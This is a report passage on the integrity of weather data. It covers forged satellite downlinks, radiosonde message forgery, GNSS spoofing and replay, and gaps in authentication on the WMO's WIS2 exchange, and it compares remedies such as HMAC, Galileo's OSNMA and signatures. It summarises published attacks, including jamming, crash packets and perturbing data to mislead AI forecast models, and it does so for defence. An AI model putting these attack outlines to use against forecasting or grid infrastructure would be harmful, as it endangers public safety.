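An attacker who wants to falsify a satellite's data from the ground can start with the radio link. Imgrund and colleagues use Metop-B, Metop-C and NOAA-15 to illustrate how much of the globe a few satellites cover. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) lists Metop-B and NOAA-15 among Earth observation satellites with unauthenticated or decryptable downlinks, along with the American GOES, European Meteosat and Chinese FengYun weather satellites.

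NASA has good reason to leave the broadcasts of its Terra and Aqua satellites unencrypted, because this lets scientists anywhere receive them, and 168 stations besides NASA's own archives do. But open data can still carry a digital signature. Encryption proves little about the origin of data once the key is public. The Korean weather agency encrypted the downlink of its GEO-KOMPSAT-2A satellite, and the keys then appeared on the agency's own website.

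Salkield and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with an unauthenticated satellite link. They examined NASA's fire-mapping service, which sends near-real-time alerts to users in more than 160 countries and relies partly on the Terra and Aqua satellites. In their scenario, the attacker transmits a stronger signal near the ground station's dish, so the receiver picks it up instead of the satellite's. The team transmitted nothing themselves, but altered archived infrared readings of California from 2015 and ran them through the same software that NASA uses. They made the software report fires that did not exist, and smoothing out the infrared peaks made it stop reporting real ones. Hiding fires was easier than faking them, because a fake fire has to pass several checks, such as not being in water.

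The researchers also found that one packet of an unexpected length crashed the processing software, because its developers had assumed that the antenna would receive only genuine satellite data. An attacker could send such packets repeatedly to stop the service from detecting fires, without having to forge any images. The researchers estimate the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000, but they did not test it against a real dish.

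Hundreds of services take their data from a few central ground stations, so an attack on one station can affect many of them. But the attacker has to be near the dish, which makes the transmission traceable, and has to attack each station separately.

In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) scanned 39 geostationary communications satellites from a rooftop-sized dish in California. Half the links carried unencrypted internet traffic, including phone calls, military asset tracking and monitoring data from power grids. They estimated that a listening station costs about $600. Most satellite terminals on the market can encrypt, so many customers had not turned encryption on. The team only listened, and it studied communications links rather than weather instruments, so the result shows more about the habits of satellite users than about the data used in forecasts.

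Signing the data on board would let receivers detect tampering on the radio link, and it would add little data if each signature covered many packets. Terra and Aqua's main imaging instrument sends its readings in packets of 642 or 276 bytes. A 64-byte signature on every 642-byte packet adds 10%, while one signature for every thousand packets adds 0.01%. Even with the 2,420-byte signatures of the quantum-resistant ML-DSA standard, one per thousand packets adds only about 0.4%. With large batches, however, one lost packet can prevent the receiver from checking any of the batch unless the satellite sends extra hashes.

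The hardware is a bigger problem. Salkield and colleagues cite the power budget and the price of fast cryptographic devices that survive in space, but give no figure for either. Operators can't add the hardware to satellites already in orbit, some of which work for decades. NOAA-21, which the United States launched in 2022, also has no authenticated downlink. A space agency would have to pay for the hardware years before launch.

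Ground stations can compare the signals they receive from the same satellite, or use a signal's exact arrival time to check that it comes from the satellite's orbit. They can also learn the small quirks of the satellite's transmitter and reject signals that lack them. However, *SATversary* (2025) showed that an attacker can gradually feed false examples to such a fingerprinting system until it accepts the wrong transmitter. Comparing signals between stations looks like the cheapest of these methods for Terra and Aqua, since volunteers already run many receivers.

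### When the operator is the forger

A digital signature cannot reveal tampering by whoever holds the private key. For example, a government that runs a weather satellite might sign all its data and share it with forecasters in other countries through the international weather exchange. Before signing, its ground station could add a pattern of tiny changes that makes a neighbour's AI model miss a storm. The certificate and signature would still pass the neighbour's checks. Attestation would do little to help, because the government also chooses which software counts as genuine.

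Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites from the United States, 14 from Europe and 3 from China. Other countries also supply some. A centre that wants global coverage therefore has to accept data from governments that its own government may be in conflict with.

An honest operator can end up in the same position. *Silent Subversion* (2026) uses NASA's satellite simulator to study a malicious component that enters through the supply chain. Inside the satellite, the component produces false sensor data in the correct format without altering the main flight software. A satellite that signed its data just before transmission would sign the false data too.

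Signatures would still be useful because they would stop everyone except the operator from falsifying the data. They would also let a centre that later discovered false data show that the data came from the holder of the satellite's key and were not altered in transit. The operator could still blame a faulty instrument or a stolen key, but not a hacker on the radio link.

### Which remedies would help

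Imgrund and colleagues recommend that services delay the large-scale use of AI forecasting unless they can fully trust their data. When they presented the study at a conference in October 2025, ECMWF had already been running the AIFS for eight months.

They also suggest that military and space users rely only on trusted sources. This would exclude a dishonest operator's satellites but make forecasts worse. ECMWF experiments that withheld whole classes of observation suggest that they could become much worse. Trusted sources can also be hacked. A centre could instead keep a doubtful satellite's data but give them less weight, which would make an attack harder while keeping some of the data's benefit.

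Engineers can make the models more robust by including attacks in the training data, so that the models learn to ignore them. For weather, Mahendran and colleagues see a difficulty that does not arise with, say, road signs. Small differences in the atmosphere sometimes lead to very different weather, so a model that learned to ignore them could miss real storms. The training would also require a great deal of computing. Imgrund and colleagues more modestly suggest that, before releasing a model, developers measure how much noise an attack needs. This takes few resources and would show buyers and forecasters which models are fragile.

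Comparing AI forecasts with physics-based ones is probably the most useful current remedy. Imgrund and colleagues consider it inadequate because a centre that checks only forecasts of extreme weather would never check those from which someone has removed a storm. This is a good objection to selective checks, but ECMWF already runs both systems and could compare every forecast. The physics-based model would probably react only slightly to the altered data and still show Katrina heading for New Orleans.

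The AI model and the physics-based forecast also disagree when no one has tampered with the data, and the AI model is often the one that is right. A forecaster who sees a disagreement can therefore conclude only that the forecast needs a closer look. Forecasters can make this comparison only while centres keep paying for the supercomputers that physics-based forecasts require.

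## Weather balloons and Galileo: authenticating radio signals

A forecasting centre that doubts a satellite's data can compare them with measurements from weather balloons. Each balloon carries a radiosonde, a disposable instrument package that measures temperature, humidity and pressure up to about 30 km and sends the readings down by radio. Scientists also calibrate satellite instruments against these readings (Ieropoulos, 2024, *The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East*). For most of their history, however, radiosondes have sent their readings with no protection against forgery.

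Most radiosondes measure wind by tracking their own position with satellite navigation, so they depend on a second radio signal that someone could forge. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began authenticating part of its signal in July 2025. Radiosonde authentication and Galileo's both use message authentication codes (MACs), but a balloon usually sends to one ground station and then falls to Earth with its key on board, whereas Galileo broadcasts to millions of receivers, any of which could leak a shared key.

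### Balloon messages without protection

According to Vaisala, more than 800 sites launch over 400,000 radiosondes a year. Each radiosonde message has a header, the readings and a checksum, and some formats add codes that correct errors caused by radio noise. None of this hinders a forger, who can compute a correct checksum for false readings.

In *CON trolling the weather*, a 2023 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, the engineer Paz Hameiri demonstrated the problem on Vaisala's RS41, the radiosonde model that about 30% of launch sites used in 2019. According to Vaisala, Hameiri altered and retransmitted messages in real time, and estimated that the equipment cost less than $100 and would work from up to 100 km away. The conference's Aerospace Village, which hosted the talk, described it as simulations of attacks, so probably nobody tested the 100 km range.

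Comparing neighbouring stations exposed the heated thermometer at Roissy, 9 km from Le Bourget, but this works less well for balloons because their stations can be much farther apart. WMO rules require a radiosonde station only every 500 km over land and recommend one every 200 km, according to *Use of radio spectrum for meteorology* (2026), a handbook from the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. A centre that receives a false balloon profile therefore has to rely mainly on its first guess to catch it.

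### A new key for every flight

Vaisala's remedy is a message authentication code (MAC) with a key that lasts for one flight. The ground station passes the key to the radiosonde before launch, discards any message whose tag does not match, and deletes the key after the flight.

The tag comes from HMAC, a method of building a MAC from an ordinary hash function, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined. Hashing the key and the message together once would be unsafe with SHA-256, because someone who saw the tag could add text to the end of the message and compute a valid new tag without the key. HMAC therefore hashes twice:

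tag = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ message))

Here H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ are two versions of the secret key, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The outer hash hides the intermediate result that the forger would need.

The full 32-byte tag adds 10% to the RS41's 320-byte message, and an 8-byte tag adds 2.5%. Krawczyk and colleagues recommended keeping at least half of the hash, or 16 bytes for SHA-256. But the 8-byte tag is safe enough here, because a forger has to send guesses by radio while the balloon is in the air. At one guess a second over a two-hour flight, the chance of hitting a valid tag is about 1 in 2.6 quadrillion, and the next flight has a new key.

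Shortening the tag matters because radiosondes have little power to spare. ITU's handbook lists transmitter power of 100 to 400 milliwatts and a reserve of signal strength at maximum range of only 0.5 to 2 decibels. Larger batteries would make the package heavier and more dangerous when it falls, and would require a bigger balloon and more gas. If a designer fits the tag in by sending every bit slightly faster, each bit carries less energy. The 32-byte tag then uses about 0.4 decibels, most of the smallest reserve, while the 8-byte tag uses 0.1. The designer could instead keep the same speed and transmit for longer. At the RS41's 4,800 bits per second, a message takes just over half a second, and the 32-byte tag adds a twentieth of a second.

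HMAC runs as software, so it needs no new chip. In April 2026 the US National Weather Service planned to buy 800 RS41 radiosondes at $196.78 each, according to *To Procure 800 each of the RS41-SGP Radiosonde* (HigherGov, 2026), a copy of the federal notice. The import surcharge on that order is about $22 per radiosonde, probably far more than authentication would add to the price.

The tag protects only the link to the ground station, and someone can still jam the signal. Because the station deletes the key, nobody who receives the data through the WMO's exchange can check the tag again.

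### The key inside a fallen balloon

Vaisala also considered Ed25519, a widely used digital signature scheme. The ground station would load a private key into the radiosonde and could share the matching public key with other stations or outsiders, who could then check the data themselves.

In Vaisala's design, the station would replace its key pair only every month or year. A station that launches two balloons a day would send up about 60 with the same private key in a month, or 730 in a year. Radio amateurs already track falling radiosondes and collect them for hobby projects. Anyone who extracted the key from one could sign false messages in the station's name until the next key change, and everyone who relied on the public key would accept them. If the balloon used HMAC instead, its key would be useless by the time it landed.

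This comparison is slightly unfair to signatures because it assumes a MAC key that lasts one flight and a signature key that lasts for months. A station could instead generate a new key pair for each flight and sign the new public key with a master key that never leaves the building. This would solve the problem of the fallen balloon, but each message would still carry a 64-byte signature, the radiosonde would still need to do more computation, and a new public key would have to be distributed twice a day. HMAC is the better choice where one station listens to one balloon. If forecasting centres abroad ever want to check balloon readings themselves, signatures with a key for each flight would be worth reconsidering.

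### Optional for buyers

Message authentication went on sale in October 2024 as an industry first, according to Vaisala (2024). It works only with the company's MW51 ground system. RS41 radiosondes still work with older ground systems, but a weather service has to replace those systems to use authentication. Vaisala's *Securing your weather data with message authentication* says that the military version, the RS41-SGM, also encrypts its readings. Hameiri found that military radiosondes sometimes had encryption switched off, which suggests that even customers with good reasons for security do not always use it.

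Hameiri advised civilian services to authenticate messages but not to encrypt them, because encryption keys are difficult to manage, the hobbyists who follow balloons would lose access, and taxpayers paid for the data. Services that don't want authentication could keep their equipment as it is, which makes the change easy to introduce but leaves adoption voluntary.

No WMO rule appears to require authentication. WMO's *Preliminary 2026 Edition of the Guide to Instruments and Methods of Observation* (2026) revises the chapters on upper winds and balloon techniques, but not the one on upper-air temperature and humidity. In a letter to national services, WMO (2026) rates the change to the upper-wind chapter as minor, so a new security requirement there is unlikely.

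Two recent notices for radiosonde purchases do not mention authentication. In March 2026 the Danish Meteorological Institute invited bids for radiosondes and ground stations for four sites in Greenland and three ships, worth an estimated 11 million Danish kroner over four years. The notice, reproduced in OpenProcurements' *Delivery of Radiosonde Systems including related Services for Danish Meteorological Institute (DMI)* (2026), lists sensors, software, training and support among the goods and services. The technical annexes could still require authentication, and a bidder might gain points by offering it, since quality counts for 65% of the score. The American notice gives only prices and quantities, although it names a radiosonde that supports authentication.

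### Genuine messages with false positions

A radiosonde that receives a false navigation signal will compute a false position and send it with a valid authentication tag, so the ground station will accept the message. The wind measurement will also be wrong, because it is calculated from the balloon's change of position over time. According to ITU's handbook, the expected accuracy of wind measurements is within 0.15 metres per second, so even a slow false drift would exceed the normal error. Many radiosondes also derive pressure from satellite-navigation altitude, so a false altitude would assign correct temperatures to the wrong heights.

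Ieropoulos tracked weather balloons in the eastern Mediterranean with an inexpensive radio receiver and a public tracking site. From 18 November 2023, some balloons seemed to be coming from Beirut, far from the usual paths, which Ieropoulos attributes to false navigation signals. The Israeli military has confirmed blocking GPS in parts of Israel as a defence against missiles and drones. The study shows false positions but doesn't measure their effect on any forecast. A gradual change in a balloon's reported position would be more dangerous than a sudden jump to another country, which is easy to reject.

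The Barents Observer reported in *Finland suspects Russia jams GPS signals vital for weather balloons* that balloons from the Arctic research centre at Sodankylä, Finland, lost their positioning several times. In *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), the Finnish communications regulator Traficom traces continuing interference to Russian territory, where Russia uses jamming to protect its important sites. It sent new official reports to Russia and the ITU in April 2026.

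One defence is to use several navigation systems at once. The RS41 radiosonde can combine GPS, Galileo and China's BeiDou, according to Meteorological Technology World Expo's *Vaisala Radiosonde RS41* (2025). In test flights in Finland in 2024, Vaisala (2024) found that radiosondes with this feature delivered 60% more usable data on average than those without it. This helps when someone jams one system, but less when the jamming covers all of them.

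Some countries track radiosondes by following their signals with a large directional antenna instead of relying on satellite navigation, partly so they can still measure winds if it fails in an emergency. These radiosondes are cheaper, but the ground antennas are larger, and height errors can become significant when a balloon drifts far from the station.

### How Galileo publishes its keys

A navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the corrections to its clock. A receiver measures how long the signals from at least four satellites took to arrive and uses these delays to compute its position and the exact time. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send counterfeit signals, an attack known as spoofing.

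Galileo authenticates its navigation messages with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The service began on 24 July 2025 after a public test that started in November 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. OSNMA adapts TESLA, an existing broadcast authentication protocol in which the sender publishes each secret key shortly after using it.

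1. Galileo's operators choose a random key and hash it, hash the result, and continue until they have a long chain of keys. Anyone who has one key can compute all the keys that follow it in this process, but nobody can work backwards.
2. The operators use the keys in the opposite order, starting with the last one they computed. They sign this starting key with a digital signature, which every receiver can check with Galileo's public key.
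3. At 14:00:00, say, a satellite sends a tag for its orbit data, computed with a key that is still secret. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
4. At 14:00:30 the satellite publishes the key.
5. The receiver hashes this key until it reaches one that it already trusts. If it succeeds, the new key is genuine, as berthub.eu's *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm* explains.
6. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag and compares it with the stored one.

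After 14:00:30 anyone can use the key to make a correct tag for false orbit data, but receivers will reject it because they accept only tags that arrived before the key became public. This timing rule lets millions of people check a MAC tag without being able to forge one that a receiver will accept, a property that usually requires a signature.

The receiver therefore needs a reasonably accurate clock that does not depend on the signal it is checking. If the clock were a minute slow, a forged tag sent at 14:00:45 would seem to have arrived in time. Ordinary tags require a clock within 30 seconds of Galileo's time. A receiver whose clock is off by up to 300 seconds can use tags whose key arrives 330 seconds later. *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025) lists both delays.

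The scheme uses very little bandwidth, since each satellite sends 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds. At that rate, a 64-byte signature would take almost 26 seconds to send. According to Cyprus Shipping News' *Updated documentation and cryptographic material* (2024), a receiver has to check at least 40 bits of tag for each set of navigation data. Those bits take two seconds to send, and a single guess at them has a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right.

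Galileo sends the authentication data in previously unused reserved fields, so ordinary receivers are unaffected. The service is free to anyone with a capable receiver. Receivers store only public information, so their owners have no secret to guard, but each receiver must prevent anyone from replacing Galileo's public key.

The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) traces OSNMA's design back to 2013, twelve years before the service began. For 2021 to 2027, the EU budgeted about €9 billion for Galileo and EGNOS, a companion system that improves accuracy. Authentication accounts for only a small part of that cost, since the budget also covers satellites and ground stations.

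The delay makes it harder to keep evidence. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute a tag, so the tag no longer shows that old navigation data are genuine. A power company that wants to prove a year later which signal its clock received needs a protected record of when the data arrived. A digital signature would remain valid without such a record, as long as the signing key stayed secret.

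Balloons could use the same method when several ground stations listen to one flight. Each flight would have its own short chain of keys, and the launch station would sign the starting key. Other stations could then check the readings half a minute late, which would not harm a weather forecast, and anyone who recovered the fallen balloon would find only keys that were already public. Vaisala's paper does not discuss this option, though it identifies the sharing of keys between ground stations as a weakness of its own scheme.

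### Genuine signals sent again

OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or jamming, as EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* acknowledges, though it makes spoofing much harder. EUSPA is the EU agency that runs Galileo's services. A jammer drowns out the signal, and authentication tags cannot restore it.

In a subtler attack, someone records the real signals, tags included, and rebroadcasts them slightly later and more strongly. Every tag is valid and the key is genuine, but the arrival times have changed, and the receiver uses those to compute its position. Radio signals travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny delays, different for each satellite, can move a balloon's apparent position by kilometres.

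The clock rule catches only long delays. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) points out that a receiver will accept genuine data, tags and keys if they arrive within the time limit. An attacker who can shift the receiver's clock can therefore make an old recording look fresh. A receiver that sets its clock from an unprotected internet time server is vulnerable to this attack.

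The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems complement it. Aviation may use OSNMA later, since standards for civil aircraft receivers are starting to include it, according to GeoConnexion's *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference*.

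A further service will authenticate the ranging signal itself, whose arrival time the receiver measures. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes it as close to completion. The service should make it much harder to build a false signal around genuine navigation data, but a recording rebroadcast after a short delay may still pass unless the receiver's own clock is very good.

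### Clocks in the power grid

Electricity networks use satellite navigation mainly for time. Instruments at substations measure the angle of the voltage wave many times a second and stamp each measurement with satellite time, so operators can compare measurements taken hundreds of kilometres apart. A difference in angle shows how power is flowing and how close the network is to instability.

In a 50-hertz network, the wave completes 360 degrees in 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one microsecond shifts the measured angle by 0.018 degrees. The usual standard for these instruments allows a total error of 1%, or about 0.57 degrees of angle, and a clock error of about 32 microseconds is enough to reach that limit. OSNMA's clock rule allows an error of 30 seconds, nearly a million times as much.

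OSNMA authenticates the satellites' clock corrections and the figures that convert Galileo's time to standard time, so an attacker can't shift a substation's clock by changing those numbers. To detect rebroadcast signals, a grid operator needs something else, such as an on-site atomic clock or a time signal that arrives by cable. An atomic clock also lets the substation keep accurate time during jamming.

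Grid operators have to update or replace their own receivers to use OSNMA. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), manufacturers worldwide were building it into commercial products by July 2026. Receivers that use only GPS do not benefit from it.

### The American counterpart

GPS does not appear to offer civilian users a comparable service yet. The most developed proposal is Chimera, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory designed for a newer civilian signal called L1C. Chimera would sign the navigation message and hide markers in the ranging signal at places that depend on a secret key. A receiver would record the signal, wait up to about three minutes for GPS to publish the key, and then check that the markers are in the right places. Chimera would therefore protect both the ranging signal and the data, while OSNMA protects only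 the data.

In August 2025 the United States launched NTS-3, an experimental navigation satellite, partly to test Chimera. Only GPS III and later satellites broadcast L1C, so a full Chimera service would have to wait until enough of them are in orbit.

Another proposal, HARS, has little official support. The RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for more resilient navigation and timing, wrote in July 2025 that HARS would need a small budget and cooperation between several government departments, but that nobody in government had been willing to champion it.

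### Smaller tags and larger signatures

In August 2025 NIST published a lightweight cryptography standard for devices with little computing power or energy, such as small sensors and medical implants. It uses the Ascon family of algorithms, which can encrypt and authenticate a message in one operation, producing a 16-byte tag. Ascon can also authenticate a message without encrypting it, so radio amateurs could still read a balloon's data. The RS41 would benefit little because it already computes HMAC. The standard will matter more to makers of simpler instruments that have no room for a full set of conventional algorithms.

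By contrast, the quantum-resistant replacements for Ed25519 and for the signature that protects Galileo's chain of keys are much longer than the originals. The table shows how long each tag or signature would take to send over the RS41's radio link, at 4,800 bits per second, and over one Galileo satellite's authentication channel, at 20 bits per second.

| Method | Size | RS41 link | Galileo channel |
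|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's minimum tag | 5 bytes | 0.01 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Shortened HMAC | 8 bytes | 0.01 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Ascon tag | 16 bytes | 0.03 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Full HMAC | 32 bytes | 0.05 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 0.11 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Falcon-512 signature (quantum-resistant) | 666 bytes | 1.1 seconds | 4.4 minutes |
| Smallest ML-DSA signature (quantum-resistant) | 2,420 bytes | 4 seconds | 16 minutes |
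| Smallest SLH-DSA signature (quantum-resistant) | 7,856 bytes | 13 seconds | 52 minutes |

An RS41 sends a message every second, which is too often to sign each one with any of the quantum-resistant methods in the table. It could sign messages in batches, as a satellite might, but this would add a delay. MACs avoid the problem because quantum computers are not expected to weaken good hash functions much. This is a strong reason to keep HMAC on balloons and Galileo's delayed keys on satellites.

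Galileo still needs a signature for the first key of each chain. Sixteen minutes is a long time for a newly switched-on receiver to wait for that signature from the satellites, but the operators replace the chain only occasionally, and a receiver with an internet connection could download the signature instead. A radiosonde flies once, so its manufacturer can change the authentication method in the next production run. A power company may keep the same satellite-synchronized clock for decades, so it will need one whose software it can update.

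## The WMO's global weather data exchange

A balloon's authentication tag protects its readings only as far as the ground station. Forecasters abroad receive those readings through WIS2, along with thermometer readings from Roissy and thousands of other stations. WIS2 is the data exchange run by the WMO, the United Nations agency for weather and climate. It began operating in January 2025 and is gradually replacing the Global Telecommunication System, which has carried weather data between countries since 1971.

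### From a national node to a forecasting centre

Suppose Station 12 reports 18.2 °C to its national weather service. The service saves the reading as a file on its WIS2 node, a server that publishes data and announces it in short notification messages. The message for this reading contains the file's web address, the time of publication and an identifier for the data. If the file is small, the message can also include the reading.

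A global broker receives the message. It checks the format and whether the country has described the dataset in the WMO's catalogue, discards duplicates and passes the rest on. A global cache then downloads the file, keeps a copy for at least 24 hours, and sends out a new version of the message with a link to that copy. The forecasting centre gets this second message through a broker and downloads the file from the cache. In its guide to the system, WMO (2025) calls for at least three brokers and three caches, so that one failure does not interrupt the flow. Most operational data should reach the whole world within 15 minutes, and some hazard warnings within two minutes.

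This design spares a small weather service from serving thousands of users. But most users never contact the country that made the measurement, so they have to trust the servers in between.

### How WIS2 protects the data

In its notification standard, WMO (2024) recommends but does not require that each message include a hash of the file. A cache should reject a file that does not match its hash. If the message has no hash, the cache should accept the file as valid and may add a hash of its own.

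Encrypted connections stop outsiders from altering data between two servers. WMO describes them as "preferred" for both messages and downloads, but the notification standard also allows plain HTTP and FTP links.

A broker logs in to a node with a username and password, which the guide tells operators not to regard as secret. Both default to "everyone". The risk is limited because the account exists to read announcements of data that are mostly open, but it becomes dangerous if an operator also lets the account publish.

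Nodes can recognise brokers and caches by their fixed internet addresses. The WMO acknowledges that attackers can hijack addresses and that a public-key infrastructure would be more reliable. It decided that the complexity of such an infrastructure would keep some countries from taking part, and that addresses are good enough for public data.

Checks are most thorough when a country joins. The country's permanent representative with the WMO has to approve the node, the country's national contact for WIS2 enters it in a register kept by the WMO's secretariat, and one of the system's regional centres tests it. In its binding manual, the WMO requires the evaluation of new centres to cover the "security, authenticity, and reliability" of their data. The tests listed in the guide cover message format, the topics under which the node publishes, and whether its servers work. These checks establish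 that the node belongs to the country, but not that a message arriving six months later came from that node.

The notification standard includes the sentence "No security considerations have been made for this standard." WMO's reason is that core data, the category it considers essential for protecting life and property, are fully open. This reasoning addresses secrecy but not authenticity, since a forecaster still needs to know who produced a temperature reading.

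### What a matching hash shows

Someone who controls a cache can replace both Station 12's reading and its hash, just as a forger on the station's own link could. If the hash matches, the forecasting centre therefore knows only that it has the file the cache's message describes. The match rules out a damaged download, which is the purpose WMO gives for the hash, but it does not show that the country published that reading.

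If the node left out the hash, the cache may have supplied the one the user receives. That hash matches the file the cache received, even if someone had already altered the file on an unencrypted link.

Comparing the whole message with the original does not help much, because caches legitimately change the message's number and link. But the data's identifier stays the same, and all caches should hold identical copies. A centre could therefore collect messages about the same reading from several caches, through several brokers, and compare the hashes to detect one dishonest cache. The guide describes accepting the first message and discarding the duplicates as the simplest strategy, but software that follows it discards the messages needed for this comparison. Changing this would require a software update but no cryptographic keys.

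The comparison would not detect a reading that was already false when it left the node. Caches also download files from one another, so a false copy could spread to several of them and make them agree.

Corrections are another weak point. If a message about the same data has a later publication time, caches treat it as a new version. Weather services need this to fix mistakes, but a forged correction that got past the brokers would replace a genuine reading that had already arrived.

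### The rules in force and the missing proposal

The manual in force is the 2023 edition, updated in 2024 and amended that November, according to WMO's *About the Manual on WIS2, Volume II*. WMO has also put online an approved text dated 20 January 2026. WMO's *WIS2 Operational Newsletter (No.3)* (2026) describes the latest amendments, including 73 new data topics and better handling of publication times. None of the amendments it names adds signatures, though its list is not complete. WMO's draft companion standard for monitoring messages still has "TODO" under security.

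The WMO commission responsible for WIS2 met in Geneva from 23 to 27 November 2026. The agenda in WMO's *Notification of the fourth session* (2026) included amendments to the manual and the readiness of data infrastructure for AI, but no item named signatures or authentication.

The most direct discussion is an exchange about aviation weather messages in the WMO's public code repository, *How are Signatures/Provenance/Integrity handled?* Someone passed on a Russian colleague's question about provenance and noted that the international format for public warnings already provides for signatures. A participant replied that aviation messages had not reached that stage. They had looked into the same signature method some years earlier, found possible implementation problems, and thought a distributed ledger might be more promising.

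The reply also noted that aviation weather travels over a closed network, which gives some assurance to users who connect directly, but not to anyone further downstream. That assurance may shrink with a gateway WMO describes, which would copy aviation weather from WIS2 into the new aviation information system. The aviation side would check that the data came from an authorised gateway, but not that they came from the weather service that produced them.

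### What signing would take

Each national centre would need a key pair, and the WMO would need a directory of the public keys. Much of the directory already exists, because the secretariat's register lists every approved node with its identifier. The smallest public keys in the quantum-resistant ML-DSA scheme are 1,312 bytes, so 200 centres' keys would take up about 260 kilobytes.

The centre would then sign part of each message. Caches change the number and the link, so a signature over the whole text would fail for every user. The signature should cover the data's identifier, the publication time and the file's hash, which caches don't change. Signing the publication time prevents someone from passing off an old message as new. The hash would have to become mandatory.

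A smaller problem is that notification messages use JSON, a text format that allows the same content to be written in a different order or spelling, while a signature matches only one exact string of characters. ETSI's *Adding JSS signature*, a proposed change to a European standard, describes verification failing for this reason. ITU-T's *JSON Signature Scheme (JSS)* (2023), a draft from the UN's telecommunications standards body, solves this by having both sides convert the text to one agreed form before signing or checking it.

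Size is a tighter constraint. The following calculation is this report's own, based on two limits in the WMO's standard. A message may not exceed 8,192 bytes, of which up to 4,096 can be data. The signature must also be in text form, and the usual encoding, base64, turns every three bytes into four characters.

| Signature method | Signature | In base64 | Left for the rest, with 4,096 bytes of data | Left for the rest, with no data |
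|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 88 characters | 4,008 bytes | 8,104 bytes |
| Falcon-512 (quantum-resistant) | 666 bytes | 888 characters | 3,208 bytes | 7,304 bytes |
| Smallest ML-DSA (quantum-resistant) | 2,420 bytes | 3,228 characters | 868 bytes | 4,964 bytes |
| Smallest SLH-DSA (quantum-resistant) | 7,856 bytes | 10,476 characters | does not fit | does not fit |

An Ed25519 signature fits easily. An ML-DSA signature leaves 868 bytes, which is barely enough for the rest of the message. A message built from the standard's example values needs roughly 800 bytes for its identifiers, times, coordinates, hash and link, plus space for the signature's label and the name of the key. Many real messages would be longer. For instance, the guide allows links with a built-in credential, which can run to several hundred characters.

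A centre could avoid the problem by leaving the data out of the message, as it already must when the data exceed 4,096 bytes, but users would need an extra download for each small reading. The centre could instead sign one list of hashes every minute or so, which would add a short delay. Either is probably better than raising the limit, which would affect every broker and subscriber.

### Poorer services, the old network and open data

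The WMO avoids a public-key infrastructure because some members would struggle with it. The adoption of WIS2 suggests that money may not be the main difficulty. According to the WMO, 92 of its 193 members (48%) had at least one WIS2 node by 30 June 2026. The share was 60% in Africa and 75% in South America, but only 26% in Europe.

Free software probably explains part of this. The WMO's wis2box package runs on 89 of the 116 nodes, so if its developers added signing, about three quarters of all nodes could get it through an update. Keeping the private key safe is harder. If a server fails and its key is lost, a weather service with two computer staff needs a quick way to register a new key, and an impostor could try to use the same process.

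WMO expects the transition from the older network to last until 2033, and its *WIS Publications* still included the old system's manual in November 2026. Gateways automatically copy WIS2 data into the old network, which groups data into bulletins and has no notification messages, so the signature would be lost. Gateways also copy data into WIS2 from countries without a node, but a gateway can sign only for itself.

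Open-data policy is a weaker objection to signing. Under the WMO (2021) policy, members share core data free of charge and without conditions. Signatures don't restrict access, since users can read a signed file and ignore the signature. Signing would strain the policy only if forecasting centres began refusing unsigned data. They would then lose observations from some of the countries with the fewest stations, and their forecasts would get worse.

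Signing would therefore have to be optional at first, and a forger could then remove the signature. The directory can close this gap by recording which centres sign everything. Receivers would treat a missing signature from one of those centres as a warning and handle unsigned messages from other centres as they do today. Signing would still not expose false data from a country that holds its own key, and the same problem exists with satellite operators.

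### Passports and internet routes

States already run a similar arrangement for passports. The chip in an electronic passport carries data signed by the issuing state, and since 2007 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, has operated a directory of the certificates needed to check the signatures. ICAO holds no state's private key. More than 140 states issue such passports, but by the mid-2020s only about half of ICAO's 193 members had joined the directory. Passport officers can get certificates in other ways, so states have less reason to join.

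Internet routing is the other useful comparison, and it is directly relevant because WIS2 relies on internet addresses. Since 2011, holders of address blocks have been able to sign a statement naming the network that may announce them. By 2024, these statements covered about half of IPv4 routes. Adoption sped up once large carriers began rejecting routes that contradicted a signed statement, while still accepting routes that had none. Forecasting centres could apply the same rule to weather data.

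Both examples suggest that the WMO should expect only partial coverage a decade or more after the start. That would still be useful, because each centre that signs its data protects it without waiting for the others.

### Aircraft and private weather stations

A national signature would show who published an observation, which is not always who made it. Airliners measure temperature and wind with their flight sensors, and many send the readings to the ground over the airlines' ordinary messaging system, which was built without authentication. A weather service usually receives the reports through the airline or its contractor. According to WMO, a node for aircraft data from EUMETNET, a grouping of European weather services, began operating in the first half of 2026. If EUMETNET signed its messages, users could be sure that EUMETNET had published them, but not that an aircraft had sent them.

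A false report on a busy route would disagree with those from other aircraft nearby, but over an ocean or near a small airport, the forecast's first guess may be the only thing to compare it with.

Private stations are harder to trust than official ones. Hobbyists, farmers and companies install them where they like and upload readings through a manufacturer's website or a volunteer network, often with only a password to identify the station. Norway's weather service has used such readings to improve its public temperature forecasts since 2018. Because there are so many private stations, neighbour checks work well against a single faulty one. But one person can register twenty stations that don't exist and make their readings agree. Someone trying to fool a check between official stations near Paris would have to heat several real thermometers. A weather service can limit the damage by giving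 a new private station no weight until its readings have agreed with those of official stations for several months.

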